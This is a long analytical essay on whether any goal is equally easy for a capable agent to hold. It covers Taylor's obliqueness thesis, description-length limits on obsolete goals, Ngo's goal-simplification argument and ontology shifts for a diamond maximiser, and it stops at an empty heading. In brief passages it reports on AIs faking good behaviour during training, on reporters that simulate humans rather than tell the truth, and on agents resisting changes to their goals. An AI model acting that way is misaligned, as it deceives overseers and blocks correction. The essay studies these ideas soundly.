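The alien in Yudkowsky's story asks for paperclips, which people already understand. If it offered to pay for "glorps" instead, and could define them only in terms of its own science, people would have to learn the concept before they could plan how to get them. They might offer the alien one object after another to see which ones earned money, which could take a very long time. An agent that wanted glorps for their own sake would also have to know what they are.

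The "at least that good" claim could still be true after this change, because both agents need the concept. But either agent would need more resources to pursue glorps than paperclips. The payment story always compares two agents with the same goal, so it can't rule out such differences between goals. The sceptic in the Arbital comments similarly complained that Yudkowsky's argument about searching for strategies seems to concern how hard goals are to accomplish, not how hard they are to hold.

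Without the alien, the agent loses a source of information. The sceptic asked whether a paperclip maximiser might stretch its definition of a paperclip once it learns that static electricity can attract paper. People working for the alien could submit a doubtful object and see whether they were paid, but an agent with no paymaster has to use its own standard. In Armstrong's combined program, the measuring part supplies that standard, so however simple it is, it must contain a test for paperclips. In the payment story, the alien does the work of specifying the goal. Specifying paperclips takes little work for an agent that is already familiar with offices, but specifying glorps could take a great deal.

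In reply to the worm example, a LessWrong commenter proposed in 2026 that this work be counted as part of the goal's tractability, which is one way to defend the strong form. Yudkowsky's wording partly supports this. Nobody can search for policies that produce many paperclips without some way of counting paperclips, so the concept is arguably part of the search. But again, the thesis might then be impossible to refute. The sceptic on Arbital saw a similar problem with the range of goals. If that range is defined as whatever goals powerful agents can have, the thesis is true by definition and doesn't specify which goals those are.

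The payment story suggests a limit on which difficulties defenders of strong orthogonality can treat as part of the goal. A difficulty belongs to the goal if people paid to pursue the goal would also face it, but counts against strong orthogonality if only an agent that wants the goal for its own sake would. On this test, learning what a glorp is belongs to the goal. Any difficulty caused by a blind spot about the pointlessness of glorps counts against the thesis. So does any extra work an agent has to do when its model of the world changes and it must decide again what its goal refers to, without an employer to ask. This fits Yudkowsky's decision to treat trouble with continuing to pursue U as a separate difficulty.

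Under the commenter's proposal, strong orthogonality could still be refuted, but it becomes a weaker claim than the one its critics usually attack. Representing glorps could take a thousand times the resources needed to represent paperclips without contradicting it. Taylor's argument that goals require fewer resources when they reuse parts of an agent's mental architecture concerns differences of this kind.

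### Trading beliefs for values

Taylor basically accepts the paperclip story but thinks it supports her own view, the obliqueness thesis. She rejects both strong orthogonality and what she calls the diagonality thesis, that final goals tend to converge to a point as intelligence increases. In her view, some components of an agent change with intelligence without all ending up in the same place, so agents don't tend to divide neatly into beliefs that converge as intelligence grows and values that stay independent of it. She guesses "very intuitively and roughly" that intelligence and values are 3 degrees apart, which would be almost diagonal, but admits it's unclear what question she is answering.

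Taylor reads Yudkowsky's story as replacing a value with a belief. Readers find it awkward to imagine wanting paperclips for their own sake, so he gives them an unusual belief, that aliens will pay, which leads to the same behaviour. Taylor suggests placing the payment in the far future, perhaps in another universe, to make it more like a final goal. If beliefs and values can substitute for each other in this way, we can't tell from an agent's behaviour alone which one explains it. Strong orthogonality is implausible for beliefs, since more intelligent agents revise theirs, and Taylor concludes that it is probably false for values as well.

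She supports this with a mathematical example of an idea she credits to the AI researcher Abram Demski. The example starts with an agent that has a probability for each possible world and a utility for each outcome. For any statement e about the world, we can make a second agent by doubling the weight of every world in which e holds, rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1, and halving the utility of outcomes in those worlds. The second agent has different beliefs and values but always makes the same choices as the first.

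In one possible world tomorrow is sunny (e holds), and in the other it rains. A factory has enough staff to run only one of two machines. The solar-powered machine would make 12,000 paperclips in the sun and 4,000 in the rain, and the water-powered one 4,000 in the sun and 8,000 in the rain. The first agent thinks the chance of sun is 0.25 and values each paperclip equally. Doubling the weight of sun gives 0.5 for sun and 0.75 for rain, which rescale to 0.4 and 0.6. With utility measured in thousands of paperclips, the machines compare as follows.

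| Agent | Solar machine | Water machine | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original beliefs and utilities | 0.25 × 12 + 0.75 × 4 = 6 | 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 8 = 7 | Water |
| New beliefs, original utilities | 0.4 × 12 + 0.6 × 4 = 7.2 | 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 8 = 6.4 | Solar |
| New beliefs and new utilities | 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 4 = 4.8 | 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 8 = 5.6 | Water |

Changing the beliefs alone reverses the choice, and halving the utilities in the sunny world restores it. Both totals in the last row are 0.8 times those in the first, because the doubling and the halving cancel in every world and leave only the rescaling, a division by 1.25. The same would happen for any other pair of machines.

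The exchange works only if utility may depend on whether e holds. The last agent values a paperclip made in the sun half as much as one made in the rain, so it doesn't simply count paperclips. If an agent's goal is just the number of paperclips, no adjustment to that goal can make up for a change in its beliefs about the weather. *Probability is real and value is complex* favours Jeffrey-Bolker decision theory, which does permit such exchanges. In this theory, an agent's preferences apply to events in the light of its current beliefs, which leaves "some wiggle room between probability vs preference". The more familiar theory of von Neumann and Morgenstern leaves none, because it takes the probabilities as given. The alien's offer also differs from the exchange in Taylor's example, because it leaves people's values alone and adds a belief that connects paperclips to things they already value.

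A defender of orthogonality could say that values resemble only those beliefs that no amount of evidence or reasoning would settle, and that these beliefs can stay fixed along with the goal. Taylor anticipates this reply and considers the exchange argument weaker than her argument about how rational an agent with limited intelligence can be. She doubts that beliefs divide so cleanly. Her model is logical induction, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by running a market in which programs bet on what a theorem prover will establish. The prover can never settle some statements, and their probabilities can end up almost anywhere. But it's hard to know in advance which statements these are, and the market keeps adjusting their probabilities to fit the probabilities of other statements. The probabilities of these unsettled statements are neither fixed at the start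 nor bound to converge on one answer. If such a system also used symbols for the utilities of outcomes, Taylor expects its judgements about those utilities to shift in the same way.

If she is right, an agent's goal may change slightly as the agent becomes more intelligent, but that is a separate problem from how efficiently it can pursue the goal. The first and last agents in the table do almost the same arithmetic, so exchanging beliefs for values doesn't make either of them noticeably less efficient. In one way, an agent that counts paperclips by a fixed test is better off than the people in Yudkowsky's story, because they might change their minds about what the aliens will reward, while the agent has no open question about the utility of paperclips. However, Taylor expects trouble eventually over what counts as a paperclip, and thinks the answer will depend partly on the agent's starting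 assumptions and partly on further reflection.

### Goals the agent can already state

The payment story is most convincing when an agent already has the concepts in its goal and a reliable test for success. The warehouse robot has both when its goal concerns the number of boxes on the loading dock. If it could plan to fill the dock for a reward, it could plan equally well to fill it as an end in itself, using the same information and planning method. The chain of subgoals makes it plausible that a different goal of this kind would change only a small part of the robot's work, although nobody has measured how small. The same reasoning applies to the rule about married couples only after the robot has learned who is married to whom, and only while its model of the world still contains boxes and senders.

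## Reaching the edge of the earth: what a goal costs in bits

Learning more about the world can leave an agent with a goal that refers to nothing. In 2024 the AI researcher Richard Ngo gave the example of someone who thinks the earth is flat, wants to reach its edge, and then learns that the earth is round. Ngo argued that this goal looks very complicated in a modern ontology. Representing an earth with an edge would require a modern person to suppose that the known laws of physics are wrong, that all photographs from space are fake, and that a huge conspiracy controls the government. The person would need this second, imaginary ontology alongside the one they believe. Ngo expects agents to avoid this by adopting a goal that is simple in terms of what they now know, such as going into space or reaching the poles.

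How complicated the old goal becomes depends on how many bits it takes to describe the second ontology. Algorithmic information theory, the mathematics of description length, gives an upper limit on that number.

### Description length and the choice of language

An object's description length, or Kolmogorov complexity, is small if the object is regular. Grünwald and Vitányi (2004) point out in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* that "one billion" seems easier to compress than 1,735,268,394, although the numbers are similar in size. A few lines of code can print a million digits of pi, but a million random digits would almost certainly need a program about as long as the digits.

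A program that describes a goal has to specify which outcomes count as success, so *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) suggests measuring a goal's complexity by the shortest description of the goal and its achievement conditions. The phrase "reach the edge of the earth" is short, but on a round earth it doesn't specify what would count as getting there.

The length of a description depends on the language, but the invariance theorem limits this dependence. In the version that Gács (2021) gives in *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness*, there is a universal language T such that, for any other programming language F,

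K_T(x | y) ≤ K_F(x | y) + c_F

Here x is the object to describe and y is any information the program can use without it counting toward the program's length. The proof uses a program in T that begins with an interpreter for F and continues with the shortest F program for x. The constant c_F is the length of the interpreter, which is the same for every x and y. Two universal languages can each interpret the other, so the lengths of an object's shortest programs in the two languages differ by at most a constant.

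However, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the constant is small. For any goal, someone could invent a language in which the digit 1 stands for that goal, but the interpreter for this language would have to contain the goal's full description. The theorem therefore guarantees that description lengths in two languages roughly agree only for objects so complex that the constant is a small part of the description length. If the interpreters are 10,000 bits long, two languages can rank the simplicity of two goals in opposite orders, even when the goals' description lengths differ by thousands of bits in each language.

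Description lengths are also uncomputable, so no general method can tell when a search has found the shortest program for an object. Writing a short program for a goal proves that the goal is simple, but failing to find one doesn't prove that it is complicated. This makes Ngo's claim about the edge of the earth hard to establish.

### Carrying the old ontology along

Let G be the goal of reaching the edge, "old" the flat-earth ontology and "new" the modern one. Suppose that p is the shortest program that reconstructs the old ontology from the new one, and q is the shortest program that states the goal, given the old ontology. An agent can run p and feed the result to q. Together, the two programs produce G from the new ontology, and the shortest program that does so can't be longer than this one. Therefore

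K(G | new) ≤ K(old | new) + K(G | old) + c

where c is the few bits it takes to chain two programs together. Gács proves this for any three objects and describes conditional complexity as a kind of one-sided distance. *Algorithmic Statistics* derives a related "directed triangle inequality". The distance is one-sided because the way back can be much longer. A physicist can describe a flat disc in a few lines, but someone who knows only about the disc would need far more than that to produce modern physics.

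The constant overhead here is K(old | new), the extra memory needed to keep the old ontology. It doesn't depend on the goal, so an agent with a thousand flat-earth goals would have to store the old ontology only once. The agent could also store the old ontology whole, without using the new one, so K(old | new) can't exceed K(old) by more than a few bits, however strange the new ontology is. The overhead's share of memory therefore shrinks as the agent grows. However, even a short translation can take a long time to run.

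The number of bits actually needed may be far below this limit. A flat-earth believer also had opinions about tides, herbs and kings, and G needs none of them, so an agent could carry just the disc and its edge. Swapping the two ontologies in the inequality gives a lower limit on K(G | new) of K(G | old) − K(new | old), give or take a few bits. But this limit is negative whenever modern science takes more bits to explain to a flat-earther than the goal does, so the inequality can show that an obsolete goal needs few bits but can't show that it needs many.

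### The same million bits as memory and as odds

Suppose, using invented round numbers, that an agent consists of 10¹² bits (125 gigabytes) and that reconstructing the old ontology from the new one takes 10⁶ bits (125 kilobytes). (For comparison, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil et al., 2026) found that programs of 1.2 million bits can adapt a trained language model to do well at some tasks.) The old ontology would then take up a millionth of the agent, so storing it would hardly affect what the agent can do.

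Taylor appeals to a random draw of programs in which every extra bit halves a program's chance of being drawn. An agent that carries the old ontology is then 2^(−1,000,000) times as likely to be drawn as an otherwise identical agent that doesn't need it.

| Extra bits | Share of an agent of 10¹² bits | How much rarer the agent becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | one hundred-billionth | 1,024 times |
| 50 | one twenty-billionth | about 10¹⁵ times |
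| 1,000,000 | one millionth | a number of times with 301,030 digits |

So the constant has a negligible effect on capability but an enormous effect on likelihood. The coding theorem, which *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (Hu, 2025) restates, shows that the many longer programs for the same agent don't make up for the rarity of the shortest one. If we weight every program that outputs an object x by 2 to the power of minus its length, the weights add up to 2^(−K(x)), give or take a constant factor, where K(x) is the length of the shortest program. If the shortest description really needs the extra million bits, including the longer programs increases the agent's likelihood by at most that constant factor.

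Some safety proposals rely on odds of this kind. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) considers whether the theories of the world that an AI weighs up could contain hidden goals. It argues that ten extra bits of "agentic instructions" would cut a theory's prior probability by a factor of 1,024 and probably make the theory's predictions worse, though it calls for more research on the threat. But an agent with a flat-earth goal needn't lose accuracy, because it can define its goal in the old ontology and make its predictions with the new one.

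An agent that also used the old ontology to make predictions could perform very badly, even if the overhead were constant. Armstrong supports the orthogonality thesis with the example of AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable environment and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. He writes that it achieves its goals better than any other agent "up to a finite constant", whatever its utility function. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that this assurance can mean little in practice. When a system only predicts, a different description language adds at most a constant number of errors, because incoming data eventually correct the initial bias. But AIXI's actions affect which data it receives, so its bias may never be corrected.

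Leike and Hutter pick an arbitrary policy and construct a language that gives a high prior probability to a hell in which any departure from the policy brings zero reward forever. AIXI then follows the policy as long as it expects even a small reward from doing so, and it never collects the evidence that the hell is imaginary. A captain who is almost certain that ships fall off the edge of the earth may likewise never sail far enough to find out. The construction can cripple an agent whatever it is rewarded for, so it doesn't make some goals harder to hold than others, and Leike and Hutter note that extra exploration alleviates the problem. But it does show that a fixed number of bits can permanently reduce an agent's capability if they affect what the agent expects.

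### Borrowing the flat earth from history

In the example, the agent needs a million bits to rebuild a whole ontology that it no longer has. But a good model of the world includes people, some of whom believed that the earth was flat. The model has to represent their beliefs to predict what they wrote or where they refused to sail. K(old | new) may then be only as long as a pointer, such as "the world as these people described it".

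*Scheming AIs* (2023), which asks whether AIs might fake good behaviour during training, gives a rough idea of how many bits such a pointer takes. If a model has 2⁵⁰ concepts that could serve as goals, a pointer to one of them takes about 50 bits. At one bit per parameter, this is one twenty-billionth of a model with a trillion parameters. Fifty bits still make an agent about 10¹⁵ times rarer under the halving prior, but a goal such as going into space needs a pointer too. If "space" and "the edge of the earth, as people once imagined it" are on the same list of concepts, the goal of reaching the edge of the earth may be hardly any rarer than the goal of going into space.

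Hu makes a similar point about communication, that the amount of information needed to convey a concept depends on what the receiver already knows. A one-line dictionary entry is enough to explain the English word "horse" to a Chinese speaker who knows horses, while people who have never seen one would need an account of its anatomy and behaviour. By the same reasoning, obsolete goals should take fewer bits to state as a world model covers more of the history of human belief. The warehouse robot doesn't model anyone's beliefs, so this wouldn't help it when loose items on belts replace its boxes, but it could still keep a copy of its earlier model.

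The conspiracies in Ngo's example are there to make a flat earth consistent with modern evidence. Describing what ancient believers thought is a different task, and it doesn't require explaining away photographs from space, which they never had.

A pointer to someone's beliefs still doesn't specify which real outcomes count as success. One short description of success is whatever a simulated believer would accept. The goal then becomes to bring about anything a flat-earther would accept as reaching the edge, which an agent could do with a tall cliff and thick fog. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a related problem with AI systems that report what another AI's predictive model knows. Such a system could translate the model's internal state into human terms, or it could work out what a human would believe and report that. *ELK prize results* considers cases where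 simulating the human is much simpler and faster than translating. In such cases, a preference for short descriptions favours the goal of convincing the believer over any goal about the earth.

Geraschenko (2016), in *I'm skeptical of Orthogonal*, asked whether an agent that maximises phlogiston is as possible as one that maximises paperclips. Phlogiston was the substance that many eighteenth-century chemists thought burning things released, and it doesn't exist. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't think the two cases had different answers. He seems to be right as far as description length goes, because any agent that knows the history of chemistry has both concepts.

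It is less clear what a phlogiston maximiser would do. If it is certain that there is no phlogiston, every outcome scores zero and it has no reason to prefer one action to another. If it gives phlogiston a tiny chance of existing, it might devote everything to the search. It might also interpret its goal as being about burning and set as many fires as possible, or as being about oxygen, which one chemist named "dephlogisticated air". Choosing among these four versions takes only two bits, but they lead to very different behaviour, and description length doesn't determine which, if any, is the original goal.

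Taylor doubts that there is a neutral way to choose a translation. Ideally, the new ontology would agree with the old one and only add detail, but she points out that this hasn't happened in the history of physics. She compares the problem to having the wrong idea of a house, which turns out to have more rooms, connected in different ways. To line up the two floor plans, one of them has to be warped. An agent could pick the translation that warps the old ontology least, but it would need a measure of warping, and Taylor thinks the choice of measure is more a matter of preference than of rationality.

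### Whether a goal shrinks with its description

Ngo's flat-earth example comes from a discussion of a broader argument, which he set out without claiming to endorse it. Intelligent agents find patterns that let them represent the world more compactly. They also represent their own goals, so the pressure to simplify should affect those too. Ngo suggests that the simplest goals are ones an agent can score by summing over many small regions of space, without reference to human conventions. "As many as possible in this room" is more complicated than it sounds, because it requires specifying where the room ends. At its extreme, the argument implies that AIs will want to fill the universe with copies of some tiny, meaningless pattern, which Ngo calls squiggles.

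A commenter called sunwillrise objected that Ngo was using "simpler" in two senses. Suppose an AI wants to pick 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 from the numbers 1 to 10. It then learns the concept of evenness, and its goal becomes to pick an even number. The description is shorter, but the AI accepts the same numbers as before. To use invented figures, the original goal takes ten bits if the AI stores a yes or a no for each number. If evenness is one of 16 concepts in the new ontology, naming it takes four. On sunwillrise's view, the six-bit reduction is a fact about the ontology, and nothing has pushed the AI towards a different goal.

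That works as long as there are only ten numbers. If the AI later encounters the number 12, the list excludes it but the concept of evenness includes it. The two descriptions are equivalent in the old ontology but not in a larger one, so an agent that keeps only the shorter description has, in effect, decided cases its original goal didn't cover.

In a reply to sunwillrise, Ngo discussed an agent that has a goal involving air and thinks of air as a basic substance. The agent then learns from chemistry that air is about 78 per cent nitrogen, 21 per cent oxygen and 0.93 per cent argon. It is now unclear whether a mixture with slightly different proportions, or one at a hundred times the pressure, still counts as air. Deciding every such case arbitrarily would make the goal very complex, so Ngo expects the agent to adopt a simpler goal, such as one about gas in general. The next ontology might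 make "gas" a messy concept too, and the goal would change again.

Ngo also argued that a translation between ontologies can't both preserve the differences between goals and make all of them simple. A counting argument supports him. Fewer than 2⁵⁰ descriptions are shorter than 50 bits, so if 2¹⁰⁰ possible starting goals all get descriptions that short, more than 2⁵⁰ of them must share each description on average. For example, the flat-earther who wanted to reach the edge and a neighbour who wanted to touch the stars might both end up wanting to go into space. Sunwillrise accepted that some goals would merge but expected each to change only very slightly, while Ngo expected larger changes.

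The inequality for K(G | new) shows that no agent has to let its goal merge with others. It can keep the original using at most K(old | new) + K(G | old) bits, plus the few it takes to chain the programs. To define air, an agent could set upper and lower limits for the three main gases, the pressure and the temperature. At ten bits per limit, this would take 100 bits, and a thousand arbitrary rulings on borderline cases would add only a thousand more, so lack of memory wouldn't force a superintelligence to replace "air" with "gas".

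Ngo has other reasons to expect goals to become simpler. He thinks beliefs and goals aren't sharply distinct, so a process that simplifies beliefs would probably simplify goals too. An agent with many conflicting goals and no easy way to resolve them would also struggle to act coherently, and one that pursues its goals hard will keep running into borderline cases. He compares this to moral philosophy, where thought experiments lead people either to add exceptions to their theories or to accept strange conclusions to keep a simple principle. These pressures don't depend on a shortage of memory, but Ngo doesn't estimate their strength.

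He also concedes that intelligence doesn't simply shrink a mind's contents. A park ranger who learns about evolution could in theory forget many facts about animals and work them out again when needed. In practice, the ranger keeps the facts, because recalling them is quicker, and uses the theory to organise them. Another commenter noted that more intelligent creatures can also represent things that less intelligent ones can't. A dog's goals seem more complex than those of a single-celled organism, and a mathematician may want to prove theorems that most people can't understand. Sunwillrise added that adults' moral goals are not obviously simpler than children's. These examples weaken the inference from greater intelligence to simpler goals, but none of them is a measurement, and comparisons between species can't show how one agent's goal changes as the agent learns.

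Yudkowsky, who had popularised the idea of squiggles, estimated a one in four chance, roughly, that an uncontrolled superintelligence would spend most of its resources on them, and said this could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. He also said it wouldn't shock him if such systems had goals far more complicated than human ones. He thought the squiggles would be small because an agent that scores a point for every object of some kind gets more points from the same matter by making each object as small as the rules allow. In his view, this has little to do with description length.

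The objection Ngo took most seriously is that AIs would resist the process. An agent that cares about air and foresees that it will come to care about gas in general has a reason to prevent the change, even if preventing it makes the agent somewhat less capable. Unlike human efforts to control AIs, this resistance wouldn't weaken as the AIs became more intelligent.

Even if the pressure to simplify prevails, the weak form of the orthogonality thesis still holds. As Ngo says, a strong tendency towards simple goals wouldn't make complex ones impossible. He rejects the much stronger claim that goals and beliefs are uncorrelated. If they were, superintelligences would be as likely as humans to have goals that involve confused concepts such as phlogiston or souls.

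### Values that reuse parts of the mind

Taylor's reading of strong orthogonality adds the code length of an agent's goal to that of its intelligence. Algorithmic information theory has an exact expression for the error in this sum. If M is the agent's mental architecture, including its world model, then

K(M, G) = K(M) + K(G) − I(M; G)

where I(M; G) is the mutual information, the number of bits that a joint description saves because M and G have something in common. On Taylor's reading, strong orthogonality requires I(M; G) to be close to zero for every goal.

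The loading-dock goal reuses variables that the warehouse robot already has. Taylor's own example is a mind that understands the world by building abstract algebraic structures and looking for analogies between them and what it observes. Values that the mind can express using those structures have short descriptions for it. In reply to a reader, she added that animals that can't do mathematics won't value mathematical beauty as mathematicians do. She also suspects that paperclips are a natural thing to care about only at roughly human levels of intelligence, and that they fit less and less well into the ontologies of more intelligent agents.

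The saving can't exceed the length of the goal's full description. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two goals each take a million bits to describe from scratch. Given a particular mind of 10¹² bits, one goal takes only 100 bits to describe, while the other still takes a million. The two resulting agents differ in size by less than one part in a million, but under the halving prior the agent with the shorter goal description is 2^(999,900) times more likely. Taylor's argument therefore refutes strong orthogonality as a claim about code lengths. It also implies that some combinations of mind and goal are far more likely than others wherever simplicity determines which agents arise. It doesn't affect the weak form, because both agents are possible, and it doesn't show that the agent with the longer goal description would be noticeably worse at achieving its goal.

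Some goals can't be shortened by reusing anything in an agent's world model. Suppose someone tosses a coin for each of 20,000 boxes, and an agent wants exactly the boxes that came up heads to reach the dock. Whatever the agent knew before the tosses, at most one in 1,024 of the possible lists has a description more than ten bits shorter than the list itself, because there are so few short programs. Almost any such goal therefore takes any agent about 20,000 bits to describe, or 2.5 kilobytes.

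## Maximising diamonds while physics changes: paying for translation again

An agent can keep an obsolete ontology in a tiny part of its memory, but it still has to judge the outcomes that its current world model predicts. Whenever the basic terms of that model change, the agent needs a new way to translate its predictions into the terms of its goal. The Arbital article *Ontology identification* explores this problem through an imaginary diamond maximiser, an agent that turns as much of the physical universe as possible into diamond.

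Diamond suits the purpose because its amount seems to have a precise definition, the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. The article gives the agent unlimited computing power and no rivals of its own kind to set other difficulties aside. The remaining problem is to find what the goal refers to in whatever world model the agent has.

We can't simply give the goal of maximising diamonds to AIXI, the idealised agent that considers every computable environment. Its hypotheses are programs that take its actions as input and output predictions of its sense data and rewards. A programmer knows what the outputs mean because they have to match, for example, the bits from a webcam. But a program's internal states can take any form. Even if a program models every atom in the world, there is no general rule for computing the number of diamonds from those states.

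AIXI can therefore maximise only functions of what it senses. If a programmer rewards it for pictures of diamonds, it will arrange for its webcam to receive them. De Blanc points out that goals about sense data avoid ontological crises, because the set of possible sequences of sensations stays the same however physics changes. He finds such goals unsatisfactory, because designers care about the world and a reward signal only stands in for it. But these goals never need translating, which gives them an advantage over goals about diamonds, regardless of how hard diamonds are to make.

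### Diamonds made of fundamental carbon

Restricting the hypotheses is one way to make diamonds findable. *Ontology identification* describes a variant called AIXI-atomic, which considers only simulated universes of classical atoms, as in the physics of about 1900. Each atom's record might begin with its element's number, such as 6 for carbon, followed by a list of the atoms it is bonded to. The utility function then counts the 6s whose lists contain exactly four other 6s.

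This goes wrong when the agent sees the results of quantum experiments. The simplest classical universe that fits them contains an enormous computer, built from classical atoms, which simulates quantum physics and controls what the webcam shows. AIXI-atomic then tries to maximise the diamonds in the universe outside this computer, and it isn't obvious what that would lead it to do. It gives no value to diamonds in our universe, because their carbon atoms are made of smaller things.

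*The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises* (2016) argues that some utility functions don't map coherently onto our physics, and that a mind with such a function would not process information in any meaningful way. AIXI-atomic supports the first claim but not the second. It still predicts its webcam correctly, using the imaginary computer, and plans towards diamonds that don't exist. Unlimited computing power lets it do this without difficulty, but a limited agent that kept the old physics in this way would have to simulate the imaginary computer for every prediction. Refusing to translate can therefore also require repeated extra computation.

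A better, common-sense response is to decide that a carbon atom was a nucleus with six protons all along and to keep counting. The article calls this utility rebinding. It offers no formula for it, but suggests writing a program that recognises carbon by its structure. The program would look for things made up of six smaller things of one kind, six of a second and six of a third, with bonds to four similar things in a tetrahedron. The designers would need to write the program only once, and the agent could then use it to run one new search after each change in its world model.

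The program works only if the designers understand the model's format well enough to guess how carbon would appear in it. If the designers instead identify the diamonds by hand, they may have to inspect the model again after each shift. The agent could ask the designers whenever it is unsure, but it would have to find them first. If it thinks of them as things made of carbon atoms, it may have trouble locating them in a universe of quantum fields.

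Rebinding also settles questions that did not arise under the old goal. Carbon-14 forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. A definition of carbon as six protons, six neutrons and six electrons excludes it, while a definition that counts only protons includes it. The article compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. Someone who valued whole human minds, and has since learned which parts make up a mind, has to decide how much to care about a creature with only some of those parts.

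### Where de Blanc's map becomes arbitrary

De Blanc's procedure for such cases uses a map φ from the states of the new model to those of the old one. In his models, a matrix Tˣ gives the probability that action x leads from each hidden state to each other state, and a matrix A gives the probability of each sensor reading. He also looks for a map in the opposite direction, which he calls φ⁻¹ although it may not be a true inverse. With both maps, the agent can predict the result of x in the new model by translating its state into old terms, letting the old model make the prediction and translating the result back. A good pair of maps makes this agree with the new model's own prediction:

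φ⁻¹ T₀ˣ φ ≈ T₁ˣ

The same should hold in the other direction, and the sensor readings should match too. De Blanc measures each mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical probability distributions and positive otherwise. He then looks for the maps with the lowest total divergence.

In his corridor example, the best map preserves the goal of standing at the right-hand end. It changes some other goals because it splits the new middle position about evenly between the old second and third positions.

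| Goal in the old corridor | Utility of the four old positions | Utility of the five new positions |
|---|---|---|
| Stand at the right end | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| Stand in the second position | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0.5, 0, 0 |
| Get as far right as possible, at one point per step | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 |

The change to the last goal affects the agent's decisions. In the old corridor, the agent was indifferent between a position in the middle and an even chance of the positions on either side of it. Now the fourth position is worth 2, while an even chance of the third and the fifth is worth 2.25, so the agent prefers the gamble. Steps of equal value would have kept it indifferent, but each step could be worth either 0.75 points, which preserves the value of reaching the end, or 1 point, which preserves the value of a step.

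A smaller example that can be solved by hand shows where such numbers come from. Suppose an agent thinks the morning star and the evening star are two planets. It assigns a utility of 1 to having its probe on the evening star and 0 to having it on the morning star. The probe can only wait, and its sensor reports only that it has landed. The agent then learns that both "stars" are Venus, so its new model has a single state. The map φ must send this state to the evening star with some probability p and to the morning star with probability 1 − p, while φ⁻¹ sends both old states to Venus.

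The only mismatch is in the new model's simulation of the old one. In the old model, a probe on the evening star stays there. After translation to Venus and back, it is on the evening star with probability p, which adds −log p to the total. The same round trip for a probe on the morning star adds −log(1 − p). The total is lowest at p = 0.5, so a landing on Venus is worth 0.5.

This answer depends on giving the two old states equal weight. If the agent had expected nine landings in ten to be on the evening star, it might reasonably weight the states by those expectations. The sum would then be −0.9 log p − 0.1 log(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.9. The agent would turn down Venus for an alternative worth 0.7 under equal weights, but would choose Venus under the expectation-based weights.

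Sometimes the procedure gives no answer. Imagine two rooms that look alike, and a single action that takes the agent from one to the other. If the new model also contains two such rooms, the agent can match them up in two ways. Both ways have a total mismatch of zero, but they give opposite goals to an agent that wants to be in the first room. The agent can't break the tie because De Blanc requires the map to depend only on the structure of the models, not on the names of the states.

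### Rescuing the utility function

In her argument from ontological change, Taylor uses this difficulty to object to strong orthogonality. She argues that more intelligent agents tend to adopt more realistic ontologies, so intelligence and goals are correlated through ontology. Known gaps in physics, such as the one between quantum theory and relativity, suggest that more ontological shifts will come. A good general method for translating goals between ontologies would remove the correlation, and Taylor promises to reconsider if someone finds one. She doubts anyone will, partly because she has looked at the problem for a while. One reader replied that this is very weak evidence, since someone might still find a generic algorithm for moving from any ontology to any other.

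A different reply is that an agent should keep its values even if no formula tells it exactly how. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* imagines a species that values warmth for its own sake and then discovers that heat is the disordered motion of particles. They could despair because heat is not a basic substance, or they could conclude that heat is real and consists of moving particles, and go on preferring warm summers to cold winters. The article recommends the second response as a default, so that if X turns out to consist of Y, Y inherits the value of X.

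Some cases need more work. If the species had valued the "heat" of chilli peppers and of fireplaces as one thing, it would have to decide whether to value both or only one after learning that they differ. If someone had theorised that the valuable thing about warmth was a fluid called caloric, the article suggests starting again from the original feeling about warmth instead of looking for whatever most resembles the fluid.

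The principle is about what a confused agent should do, while Taylor's argument is about what intelligent agents will tend to do. The article concedes that coherence doesn't determine the choice of translation. An agent that has erased its interest in warmth is as consistent as one that values moving particles, and neither has any reason to become the other. This is close to Taylor's view that the choice is a matter of preference. It also means that a designer who wants an agent to keep a goal has to supply the preferences that guide the translation, because making the agent more intelligent won't produce them.

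How much effort a rescue takes depends on whether the agent can rewrite itself. An AI that can do so might attach the value of warmth directly to the motion of particles once, and then plan as before. People can't rewire their emotions, so the article advises them to imagine a feeling of warmth whenever they picture fast-moving particles, which would take effort each time.

### What physics students keep

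*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* assumes that even a superintelligence would have to keep spending effort translating between basic physics and a human-scale idea of bent wire to stay devoted to paperclips. A reader objected in 2026 that people keep their goals across ontology shifts with hardly any effort. Students who take an introductory course in quantum mechanics don't usually change their taste in art or stop having sex, even though the course overturns their picture of what the world is made of.

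The answer in the same discussion was that it depends on the shift. A person's goals can change a great deal if they lose faith in an all-powerful, all-good creator, or if they come to think "I" refers to a pattern of computation instead of a particular collection of atoms. The students' tastes are about paintings and people, which still exist after the course. But a believer who wants to do whatever God commands, and then loses their faith, has a goal that refers directly to something they no longer think exists. Someone who wants to go on living, and comes to see themselves as a computation, has to decide whether a perfect copy would count as their survival.

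The students also don't need to translate much, because they keep using their old ontology. They think about wave functions in the laboratory and still think about people at dinner. A realistic diamond maximiser might do the same. *Ontology identification* predicts that such an agent would have a map of the world at several levels, representing wings for aerodynamics, atoms for chemistry and nuclei for nuclear engineering. A discovery about quarks would change the lowest level and its links to the next one up, but could leave the level that contains diamonds unchanged.

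But a student rarely has to apply their tastes to anything outside ordinary life. A maximiser searches for whatever scores highest, including arrangements of matter that nobody has seen before, so it is much more likely to have to decide whether something like carbon-14 counts. It may also go through many more shifts. In the 2026 discussion, the defender of the essay's view argued that a larger increase in intelligence brings more shifts, and that some of them change goals. If each shift had an independent 1 per cent chance of changing an agent's goal, the goal would survive a hundred shifts only 37 per cent of the time. These numbers are only illustrative, and the 37 per cent measures how likely the goal is to last, not how efficiently the agent pursues it.

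### A translator that grows with the predictor

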